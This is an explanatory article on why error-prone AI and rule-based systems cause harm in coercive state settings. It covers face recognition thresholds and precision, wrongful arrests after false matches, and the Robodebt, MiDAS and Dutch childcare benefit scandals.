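# When unreliable AI is more dangerous than reliable AI in coercive settings

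## What counts as unreliable AI, and what makes a setting coercive?

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to arrest, whose benefits to stop and what to bomb. These systems make mistakes, and officials sometimes act on those mistakes. Much of the public worry about AI is instead about systems that work very well for someone who means harm. Making a system more accurate can reduce the first danger but increase the second, because the same improvement can spare innocent people a false accusation and help a police state find dissidents. Which danger is greater in a given place depends on how often the system errs, how many people it screens and what officials do with its output.

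### Coercive settings

In a *coercive setting*, the state can use force on a person or withhold something the person needs, the person cannot opt out, and errors harm someone other than the operator. This covers arrest, fines, benefit cuts, deportation and killing. By contrast, a streaming service that recommends a bad film wastes a few minutes of the viewer's time. The viewer can ignore the suggestion or cancel the subscription, so the company has a reason to improve.

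Michigan's MiDAS, an algorithm for detecting unemployment benefit fraud, meets all three criteria. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022) reports that it falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. One of the people flagged, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Russell had no other unemployment office to turn to, and the financial harm fell on him rather than the agency.

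The same machine can be coercive for one person and optional for another. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that US citizens entering the country may decline face recognition and have their photos deleted after 12 hours, while non-citizens must take part and the government keeps their photos for 75 years. It also describes a case just outside the definition. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to identify suspected shoplifters. Acting on bad matches, staff confronted customers, expelled some and searched an 11-year-old girl. The harm from these errors fell on customers, but a shop cannot jail anyone, and most people can buy their medicine elsewhere. The case would become coercive under this definition if the shop passed its matches to the police.

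### Capability and reliability

*Capability* is what a system can do at its best or on average. *Reliability* is how consistently it is right under the conditions in which people actually use it. In face recognition, the Federation of American Scientists reports that the best system in US government tests misses about one match in 500 when comparing two police mugshots of the same person. The miss rate rises to about one in 30 when the query is a kiosk photo and the database holds visa pictures, and even those conditions are fairly easy. If a police force buys software because of its accuracy on mugshots and then uses it on grainy footage of a man in a hood, it has a capable system that is unreliable in use.

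Poor inputs are only part of the problem, since some systems give different answers to the same input. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this in AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks in several steps. They ran each task five times and recorded the share of successful runs, *p*. Their score for consistency on a task is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over all tasks. Suppose one agent always solves half of the tasks and always fails the other half, while a second agent has an even chance on every task. Both are 50% accurate. The first scores 1 for consistency and the second, over many runs, scores close to 0. A supervisor could learn which cases to keep away from the first agent, but no such lesson is available about the second. (An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so consistency alone is not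 reliability in the sense used here. The system has to be right as well.)

The study covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and combined consistency with robustness to faults and rewording, and with how well an agent's stated confidence matched its results. Accuracy rose a great deal over the period, but overall reliability rose only moderately on a set of customer-service tasks and barely on a set of general research tasks. Recent models were noticeably better at judging their own chances of success and broke fewer rules, but they were not much more consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

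The study's evidence is narrow, since it comes from two benchmarks and neither involved policing or welfare. It does show that capability and reliability can vary separately, so a buyer cannot infer one from the other. Rabanser and colleagues also point out that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a person who checks its work but unacceptable when it acts alone. The severity of the failures matters as well as their number. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic, a pattern that an average error rate hides.

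### Errors and thresholds

Most of the systems at issue score people or objects and flag those whose score passes a cutoff, the *threshold*. A *false positive* is an innocent person or civilian object that the system flags. A *false negative* is a real target that it misses. The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent people and civilian objects that the system flags, and *sensitivity* is the share of real targets that it flags.

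Lowering the threshold catches more real targets but also more innocent people. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives figures for the face-matching software in the UK's Police National Database. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people whose picture was in a set of about 180,000 reference images, and 3,914 for people who were not in the set.

| Threshold | False positive rate: searches for an absent person that returned a match | Sensitivity: searches that found the right person |
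|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |

Lowering the match threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 seems worthwhile. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70 raises sensitivity by less than one percentage point, with a false match in nearly a third of the searches that should return nobody. The averages also hide a racial disparity. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects.

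The operator therefore decides whose losses count when it chooses the threshold. In September 2024 British police chiefs learned of the bias and ordered a higher threshold, which cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that the chiefs reversed the order the following month after forces complained about losing leads. Some of the lost matches were presumably correct, and failing to identify a rapist harms the public as well as the police. But forces notice a missing lead at once, whereas a false match first affects the person wrongly matched. The Home Office responds that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it.

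### Base rates and precision

Neither sensitivity nor the false positive rate answers the question an officer faces when a flag comes up, which is whether this flag is right. The share of flags that are correct is the system's *precision*. It depends on a third quantity, the *base rate*, meaning the share of real targets among all the cases screened:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

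Suppose a system screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are wanted, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 90 of the wanted people and misses 10. It also flags about 1,000 of the other 999,900 people, so only 90 of its roughly 1,090 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%. Yet it classifies 99.9% of the crowd correctly, and an officer who has heard only that figure will probably *overtrust* the system, relying on it more than its reliability warrants. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, can make this worse.

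A false positive rate of 0.1% is a realistic concern. British police guidance suggests that live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, should stay below one false alert per 1,000 people in most situations. The guidance appears in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which found that the product did better than this limit. At a threshold used in some police deployments, its sensitivity was 89%, with one false alert expected per 5,700 people for a watchlist of 18,000 images. In the example above, those rates give 89 correct flags and about 175 false ones, a precision of about a third. Cutting the watchlist to 1,800 images cuts the expected false alerts tenfold, because each face has fewer chances to resemble someone else's, and raises precision to about 83%. The false alert rates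 are rough because the laboratory scaled them down from a larger test that produced only seven false alerts, from three people.

Real deployments can do far better still. Between September 2024 and September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces. Of 2,077 alerts, 2,067 were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. That is a precision of 99.5%. Precision was this high because the false positive rate was only about one in 300,000 and because at least one passer-by in about 1,500 was on the watchlist, against one in 10,000 in the worked example. If the system had only just met the guidance, the same crowd would have produced about 3,000 false alerts and precision would have dropped to about 40%. Mass screening can therefore be precise, but one error rate is not enough to judge a system.

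The Metropolitan Police's own log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), records true and false alerts but not how many wanted people the cameras missed, because nobody knows who walked past unrecognised. So sensitivity usually has to be measured in staged tests, with volunteers whose identities the testers know.

Two recent London trials come close to isolating the effect of the base rate. In Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras with one false alert, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The pilot led to 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The British Transport Police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology (Liang, *London expands LFR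 despite weak results from rail trial*, 2026). Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, reported in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that the first 330,000 faces had produced one false alert and no correct ones, which means precision was zero at that point. One false alert is too few to pin down a rate in either place, but nothing here suggests that the station cameras wrongly flagged people more often. Almost nobody on the watchlist seems to have passed the station cameras, probably in part because the list was limited, according to Transport for London, to people linked to serious offences such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault.

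A *wrongful action* is an arrest, debt, benefit cut or strike based on a false positive. The false positive alone is not yet an injury, because officials decide whether to act on it. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports what happened to all ten people whom the system falsely flagged that year. Officers did not stop four of them, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none. In Michigan, by contrast, a false positive led to bankruptcy.

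### Harm from errors and harm from competent abuse

The harms described so far come from errors. The other danger is a system that works exactly as an abusive user wishes. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that every flag were correct. Brian Russell would not have gone bankrupt. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Chinese government widely uses face recognition in its surveillance of the Uyghurs. That surveillance would continue, and would probably be more effective.

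Precision does not measure this second kind of harm. A "true" alert in London means only that the face belongs to someone on the watchlist, whether or not that person should be on it. Fewer than half of the Metropolitan Police's true alerts in 2024–25 ended in arrest, partly because the lists include people whose court conditions officers want to check. Listing them may be proper, but a government that lists journalists can also report a precision of 99.5%, and each gain in accuracy harms those journalists. Some critics object to accurate scanning even when the list is defensible. Big Brother Watch (2025) called the London cameras a mass surveillance tool that risks making the city "feel like an open prison", and better software would not address that objection.

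### Systems that are not machine learning

Some of the best-known failures involved no machine learning, the technique by which software derives its own rules from data. Australia's Robodebt scheme issued welfare debts using arithmetic, averaging a person's annual income across fortnights. Raji and colleagues cite scholar Rashida Richardson's observation that many systems public agencies call AI are simple models that people wrote by hand.

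These cases still bear on the question because a flag leads to a wrongful action in much the same way. Precision is calculated the same way however the software works, and a caseworker looking at a fraud alert often cannot tell whether a neural network or a spreadsheet produced it. The cases also show that a consistent system can be unreliable. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, so a bad rule makes the same error in every file it fits. Such cases are weaker evidence about faults peculiar to learned systems, such as an agent that changes its answer when someone rewords the request, and they cannot show that machine learning in particular caused the wrongful action.

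## How does a false face match lead to an arrest?

When police have a picture of a suspect but no name, they can use face recognition to search a photo database for similar faces. If the culprit is not in it, everyone the search returns is innocent. A false match leads to an arrest when officers treat one of these lookalikes as the culprit and then gather evidence that only seems to confirm the match.

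Robert Dillon's case in Florida shows each step. Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. Almost ten months later, police arrested Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, represents him in a lawsuit. Its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) describes the investigation in detail, but it is one side's account, and the police dispute part of it.

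### From a camera still to a list of names

A search starts from a *probe image*, the picture of the unknown person. In Dillon's case, an officer used his phone to photograph a computer screen showing the restaurant's security footage. The unknown man's face was in low resolution, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched with these photographs rather than a frame copied from the video file, which would have kept more detail.

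The software converts the face into a *template*, a set of numbers that describes it. It then compares this template with those of stored photographs and gives each photograph a *similarity score*. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reports that the system that flagged Dillon serves the whole state. In 2022 it held more than 38.5 million images, including driving licence photographs, so people without a criminal record can appear in the results.

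A search can return nobody if the similarity threshold is high enough. But investigators often want leads, so they may set the threshold to zero. The software then returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, no matter who is in the picture, according to *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If the culprit is not in the database, the false positive rate is 100%.

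Someone then has to choose among the lookalikes, which is difficult even for specialists. The ACLU complaint cites an average error rate of about 30% for professional face examiners on simulated searches. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the software tends to fail on pairs of faces that people also find hard, and that adding human judgement sometimes makes the result less accurate than using the software alone. In Dillon's case, a sergeant at the sheriff's office passed one name to the investigating officer, Scott O'Connell. Dillon's lawyers believe the sergeant did not mention how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored.

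### Why a "93 percent match" is not a 93% chance

The result appears in O'Connell's notes as "a 93% match on facial features". That figure is a similarity score, which measures how alike two templates are, not the probability that Dillon was the man in the picture. Each company chooses its own scale, and some systems give scores from 0 to 1,000.

The chance that a match is correct depends on how many strangers would score as highly and on whether the culprit is in the database. Suppose one stranger in a million would score 93 or more against a particular still. In a database of 38.5 million different people, about 39 strangers would reach that score. If the culprit is also in the database and scores as highly, each of these roughly 40 people has about a 2.5% chance of being the culprit. If the culprit is not in the database, the chance is zero. Other evidence should then raise or lower the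 estimate, and an address 300 miles from the crime should lower it.

The ACLU used Amazon's face recognition software to compare members of the US Congress with a set of mugshots. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the software matched 28 of them to photographs of other people at its default threshold of 80%. Amazon replied that police should use a threshold of 99%. That would have produced fewer false matches, but a score of 99% still doesn't mean there is a 99% chance that two photographs show the same person.

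### Why a lineup repeats the error

Police often show a photo of the matched person to a witness next. In Dillon's case, they prepared six photographs, his own and five *fillers*, which are photos of people police know to be innocent and choose because they look like the suspect.

This can be a useful test when the suspect came to police attention for reasons unrelated to his appearance. If he is innocent and the witness is guessing, the witness has about a one in six chance of picking him. A face search removes much of that protection. The software selected Dillon from millions of photographs because he resembled the culprit, while the police selected the fillers because they resembled Dillon. He was therefore likely to look more like the culprit than any filler did, and a witness with a good memory of the culprit might well choose him. The police would learn from that choice only that Dillon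 looked like the culprit, which they already knew.

The witness was the restaurant's manager, and nobody showed the photographs to the girl. The manager said she was 100% sure, although she had been busy that night and had not followed the whole encounter, and more than two months had passed. But she also said the suspect was a regular customer whom she had seen several times. If so, she knew his face better than most witnesses would, and she still picked the lookalike.

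Yu and Wessler of the ACLU attribute at least seven wrongful arrests in the US to lineups of this kind. Three were in Detroit. The city's police chief later conceded that going straight from a face recognition search to a lineup can taint the lineup, according to the ACLU's *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*. Detroit has since barred officers from seeking a warrant based only on a search match and a lineup identification.

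### From the lineup to the warrant

O'Connell also had evidence against the match. He telephoned Dillon on the day he received the name, and Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell later requested licence plate records, which showed that no plate reader in the county had recorded either of Dillon's vehicles around the date of the crime. Dillon could still have travelled another way. The distance was stronger evidence, because a man from Fort Myers was unlikely to be a regular at a restaurant 300 miles away. According to the ACLU complaint, O'Connell told the judge about the 93% match and the lineup but left out all of this evidence.

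The judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024, and a deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August. He spent the night in jail and had to pledge his truck to get out on bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges in October after he sent them text messages suggesting that he had worked as normal on the day of the crime, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

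Dillon sued in June 2026, and his lawyers filed the amended complaint in July. Jacksonville Beach police say prosecutors decide whether to go ahead with a warrant. According to Biometric Update, police also say two witnesses picked Dillon, although his complaint describes only one. A second witness who saw the same photographs would add little, because the same resemblance could mislead both.

Judges sometimes issue arrest warrants without being told that face recognition software identified the suspect. Yu and Wessler describe how a bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraud suspect to a list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that face recognition had identified her, but told police in two others only that the suspect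 had been "recognized". Detectives compared the photographs, thought they looked alike and obtained warrants without telling the court about the search. Williams, who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

### Four other arrests

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop in 2018. The image they ran through face recognition software was a poor still from the shop's video, with a shadow over the thief's face. The police had no eyewitness, so they showed the video to an employee of the shop's insurance company, who picked Williams from a set of photographs. The employee had not seen the theft and could only compare pictures, as the software had already done. The police did not check Williams's alibi. He had been driving home from work at the time, TechYes reports. He spent about 30 hours in custody. He sued, and the city settled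 in 2024, for $300,000 according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such claims.

Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail and needed two years to clear his name after St. Louis police arrested him for the beating of a security guard. The image they ran through facial recognition was a grainy picture of a hooded man with part of his face hidden. The Federation of American Scientists reports that officers steered the guard towards Gatlin, which they later admitted was improper, and that they had no evidence to corroborate the identification. The Federation dates the arrest to 2020, and the ACLU dates it to August 2021.

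In spring 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. A match from a neighbouring police department's software led police to Angela Lipps, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). MPR News reports that Fargo's police chief said the software had linked Lipps to a photograph on a fake card, not to surveillance footage. A forger can use someone else's face, so even a correct match to the card would not have shown who was at the bank counter. A Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's driving licence and social media photographs, as Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026) reports, but this was another test of resemblance, like a lineup. In an email to CNN, quoted by KEYT, the chief said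 that investigators had also taken steps "independent of AI".

US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025, while she was babysitting four children. She had never been to North Dakota, and her bank records placed her more than 1,200 miles away, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. She left jail on Christmas Eve, more than five months later, after her lawyer produced those records. By then she had lost her home, her car and her dog. Officers had a chance to look sooner, because six Fargo detectives were sent an email about her arrest in July, according to Kramer's *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error*. The false match may not account for the whole delay, because Tennessee authorities dealt with a probation matter before they sent her north.

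Lipps sued the city and the detective in September 2026 on five counts, including malicious prosecution. The police chief had admitted errors in March but had not apologised to her (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). The city now denies all her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the $10 million suit (Electric 94.9, 2026, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*).

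In Britain, police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles from his home in Southampton. His solicitor, Gould, writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that a search had matched a security camera still to a photograph more than four years older than the crime. Choudhury had no convictions, and the police held his photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him once before. He spent almost ten hours in custody, until the officers who came to interview him saw that he was clearly not the man in the picture. Anyone who had compared the two faces with similar care before the arrest could have prevented it. Choudhury is pursuing a civil claim against the police.

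### Test accuracy and poor images

These errors can seem surprising given the software's results in NIST's tests, which the Federation of American Scientists summarises. By 2025 the best system could search 1.6 million mugshots and falsely match only about one in 300 people who were not among them, while missing about one in 2,000 who were. Its error rate on this task was a fifth of the best rate in 2020. The March 2026 figure of one miss in 500, for pairs of mugshots, used a threshold that allowed only one false match per million comparisons.

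Both results come from good photographs of people facing the camera. A blurred or shadowed still loses some of the detail that distinguishes faces. The culprit's photograph then scores lower and may fall down the list, leaving a stranger at the top. Two poor pictures of different people may also look alike because they are blurred in the same way. The tests with people who are absent from the database also use a threshold, so the software can correctly return nobody. It cannot do this in an investigative search with the threshold at zero.

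Nobody knows face recognition's error rate on real police stills. To measure it, testers would need a large collection of surveillance pictures of people whose identities they already knew, and no such collection exists with the demographic information needed to compare groups. The Federation of American Scientists believes errors may be many orders of magnitude more common under poor conditions than in controlled comparisons of two photographs.

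The 2019 NIST study by Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms on 18 million images of 8.5 million people to see whether error rates differed between demographic groups. False positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. In the better-quality immigration photographs, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China reversed the pattern for East Asian faces, which suggests training data explains some of the gap. Women, children and older people also had higher false positive rates than middle-aged men.

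The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, objected to news coverage that applied these results to face recognition in general. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* notes that anyone can submit an algorithm to NIST, including small research groups, and argues that governments should use only the most accurate. For some of the best search algorithms, NIST could not detect any difference in false positives between demographic groups. ITIF also looked at 17 leading algorithms for comparing two photographs. When the false positive rate for white men was 0.01%, more than half of these algorithms had a rate of 0.03% or less for Black men, Asian men and white women. That is up to three times as high, but amounts to at most two more errors per 10,000 comparisons.

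The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company made a similar case to the Federation of American Scientists, saying that the racial gap in practice is a factor of about 1.5. But in the Federation's own reading of NIST data from March 2025, the false positive rate for West Africans averaged about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans across the ten best systems. Part of the disagreement is about whether to compare error rates by their ratio or their difference. A large ratio matters little when both rates are tiny, but both rates rise with poorer images and looser thresholds. The gap that the National Physical Laboratory found for Black people in the British police database extended to Asian men, for whom Gould cites a false positive rate of 5.3%, compared with 0% for white men.

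ITIF is right that a careful buyer can greatly reduce the demographic gap, but doing so would not have prevented all of these arrests. Most of the Americans known to have been wrongly arrested are Black, but Dillon and Lipps are white. As Grother and colleagues point out, a search with no threshold returns the same number of candidates whatever the suspect's race, so the outcome depends on how well people judge the list. That judgment can also be biased, because people are generally worse at telling apart faces of races other than their own.

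### Why nobody knows how often this happens

Published counts of wrongful arrests in the US differ. The Federation of American Scientists reported at least nine as of March 2026. Yu and Wessler listed 14 in April, and the ACLU's figure had reached 15 by June, when CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* referred to "over a dozen". These counts can rise without new arrests because a case can take years to become public. Kimberlee Williams was arrested in 2021, but her arrest did not become public until April 2026.

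Even the longest of these lists, Yu and Wessler's, leaves out Alain Vizcay Osorio. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank, and a federal judge allowed his lawsuit to proceed in November 2026, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

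Calculating an error rate from a count requires knowing how many searches police run and how many false matches they never discover. Police seldom publish either figure. ITIF notes that agencies in San Diego made 25,102 searches in 2018 but did not track the results. It estimated that a leading algorithm would have produced 13 false positives and 33 misses if half of the people searched for had been in the database. ITIF assumed that San Diego's pictures were as good as NIST's and that police applied a strict threshold, so its estimate cannot show how many errors occurred.

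Undiscovered errors are the harder problem. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, some defendants did not know that face recognition had played a part in their arrest, so they had no reason to challenge the match. The known cases also include many people with unusually strong alibis. Dillon, Lipps and Kimberlee Williams all lived hundreds of miles from the crime. An innocent person who lived around the corner and spent the evening alone would have much more trouble proving it, and might plead guilty to get a shorter sentence. The published counts are compatible with the 15 known wrongful arrests being the only ones, which would make them rare, or with a total of 750, if only one in 50 is known.

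### A false gun alarm in Baltimore County

An AI camera can also put an innocent person in danger without identifying anyone. At a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, one wrongly flagged a student as carrying a gun. The OECD's *AI Misidentification Leads to False Arrests and Wrongful Detentions in U.S. Policing*, an entry in its AI incident monitor, attributes the harm to both the false output and people's overreliance on it. Guns are extremely rare in schools, and on a day when no student has one, every alarm is false, however accurate the detector. Police also have much less time to check an alarm than a face match. O'Connell had more than seven months between receiving Dillon's name and requesting a warrant, while officers who believe a student is armed may have only minutes.

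## How does a faulty fraud flag lead to a debt or a lost benefit?

A welfare agency that finds a mismatch in someone's records usually has months to check it. But agencies in Australia and Michigan treated the mismatch as proof and left the person to refute it. Anyone who could not, or who never saw the agency's letter, could end up with a debt. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a risk model to choose whom to check, and under the rules there, a small paperwork mistake could lead to a debt of thousands of euros.

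### Robodebt and income averaging

Australian benefits depend on what recipients earn and report each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered whole years. Robodebt, a scheme the government launched in 2015, divided a person's annual income equally among 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher and the person did not supply better evidence, the government demanded money back.

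Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits with no income. She reports all of this correctly. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Under simplified rates, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$150. Someone earning A$1,000 would be entitled to only A$125, so the system calculates that she received A$425 too much in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. It raises a debt of A$5,525, although she owes nothing.

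Income averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year, but many benefit recipients don't, as Peter Whiteford explains in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation). Whiteford studied the method for the royal commission that later investigated robodebt. Students are especially likely to get a wrong result because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

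The government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the royal commission. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, which may include people affected in other ways.

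Many recipients challenged their debts and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members rejected income averaging in many cases while the scheme continued. Each ruling cleared only one person's debt, so other people kept getting the same letter. The royal commission later recommended publishing these kinds of tribunal decisions so that other claimants and their lawyers could find them.

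In November 2019, three years after heavy public criticism began, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful at about the same time. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based even partly on averaged income, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

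All these debts were cancelled, though some recipients had presumably misreported their income and been overpaid. Averaging could not show which ones, so the share of false debts remains unknown. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

### MiDAS and the unanswered questionnaire

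Michigan's MiDAS system looked for discrepancies between the wages employers reported and the benefits people claimed. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit against two of the state's contractors, describes what happened next. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 days on paper. If they did not reply in time, MiDAS recorded that they had deliberately deceived the agency. The software had no way to assess intent, and some multiple-choice answers also produced a finding of fraud, even if the claimant said that any false statement was unintentional.

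Often nobody checked MiDAS's fraud findings, which it usually made at night. In claimant Kristen Mendyk's file, the system moved cases from "pending" to "closed" within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Staff could make the decision instead, but they followed the same rules as the software. A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review each decision the system recommended, but the agency chose full automation. Its new questionnaire also no longer warned claimants that failing to respond would count as fraud.

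The most often quoted error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from a first review in which the state found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results of a later review, which covered all the cases from October 2013 to August 2015 that claimants had not appealed.

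| Review | Who made the original decision | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review, 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review, 2017 | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review, 2017 | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The full review found that only 15% of the computer's own fraud findings were correct, and that about 44,000 fraud findings were wrong. The state was reviewing its own work, but judges had also rejected most of its misrepresentation findings, upholding only 8%, according to Fox 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The reversal rate was lower for cases that an investigator handled, which suggests that human involvement helped, although those may have been different kinds of cases.

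Claimants could still owe money after a fraud finding was reversed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency found that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits to which they were not entitled but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS had often correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly labeled it fraud, which carried a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.

Michigan, like Robodebt, treated average earnings as actual earnings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) analyses 6,872 reversals among the cases that staff had handled. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter and so assumed that the person had earned money in weeks when they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later prohibited this use of averages. On review,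 the agency dropped such cases for lack of proof unless the employer supplied week-by-week wages, so some of these people may have been working while they claimed benefits.

The agency stopped automated fraud decisions in August 2015. By February 2019, it had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). The refunds averaged about $520 per person and did not cover other losses. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that some claimants lost their homes or cars and that some were still failing credit checks years later. In 2022, the state's highest court ruled that people could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights. A settlement in January 2024 gave $20 million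 to about 3,000 of them, or roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency supervisors who ran the system were not liable because the claimants had not shown that the procedures broke clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). By then Michigan had banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer identifies. It is now replacing the software too, and in February 2026 the agency closed its offices for several days to prepare the part that handles employers' taxes, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA closed 3 days next week for Presidents Day and system upgrade* (2026).

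### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. It used an algorithm to score applications for risk, and staff examined those with high scores. Over six years, the authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The accusations put families into debt and pushed some into poverty. The use of the algorithm became public in 2019, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

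A high score alone did not create a debt. The debts were so large because, under what the Dutch call the all-or-nothing approach, a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's allowance. If she had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 of her own contribution, she might have to repay all €10,000.

A parliamentary inquiry into how this had happened blamed all three branches of the state (Tweede Kamer, *Blind voor mens en recht* ["Blind to people and the law"], 2024). Parliament passed badly designed laws and failed to correct them. Officials stopped distinguishing fraud from honest mistakes and acted unlawfully. The administrative courts knew about the distressing cases that resulted but did not protect the people involved. Agencies also had a financial reason to look for more fraud, even where there was none, because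 the government expected to recover wrongly paid benefits.

The number of wrongly accused parents doesn't show the algorithm's error rate, which depends on how many parents it flagged and how many of those had done nothing wrong. The algorithm may not have selected all 35,000, because the authority also had other ways of finding suspects, including a separate register of fraud signals and a project aimed at childminders. The state has since offered recognised victims a flat payment of €30,000, and those with greater losses can claim more.

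The inquiry also describes SyRI, a separate Dutch system that combined records from several agencies to find possible benefit fraud. SyRI gave people points for unlikely circumstances. A person living alone who used very little water could get 50 points, and someone with three or more dogs could get up to 20. Someone who had been on welfare for five years without claiming certain extra help could get 100. The ministry acknowledged in its notes that such a person might simply be living in severe poverty.

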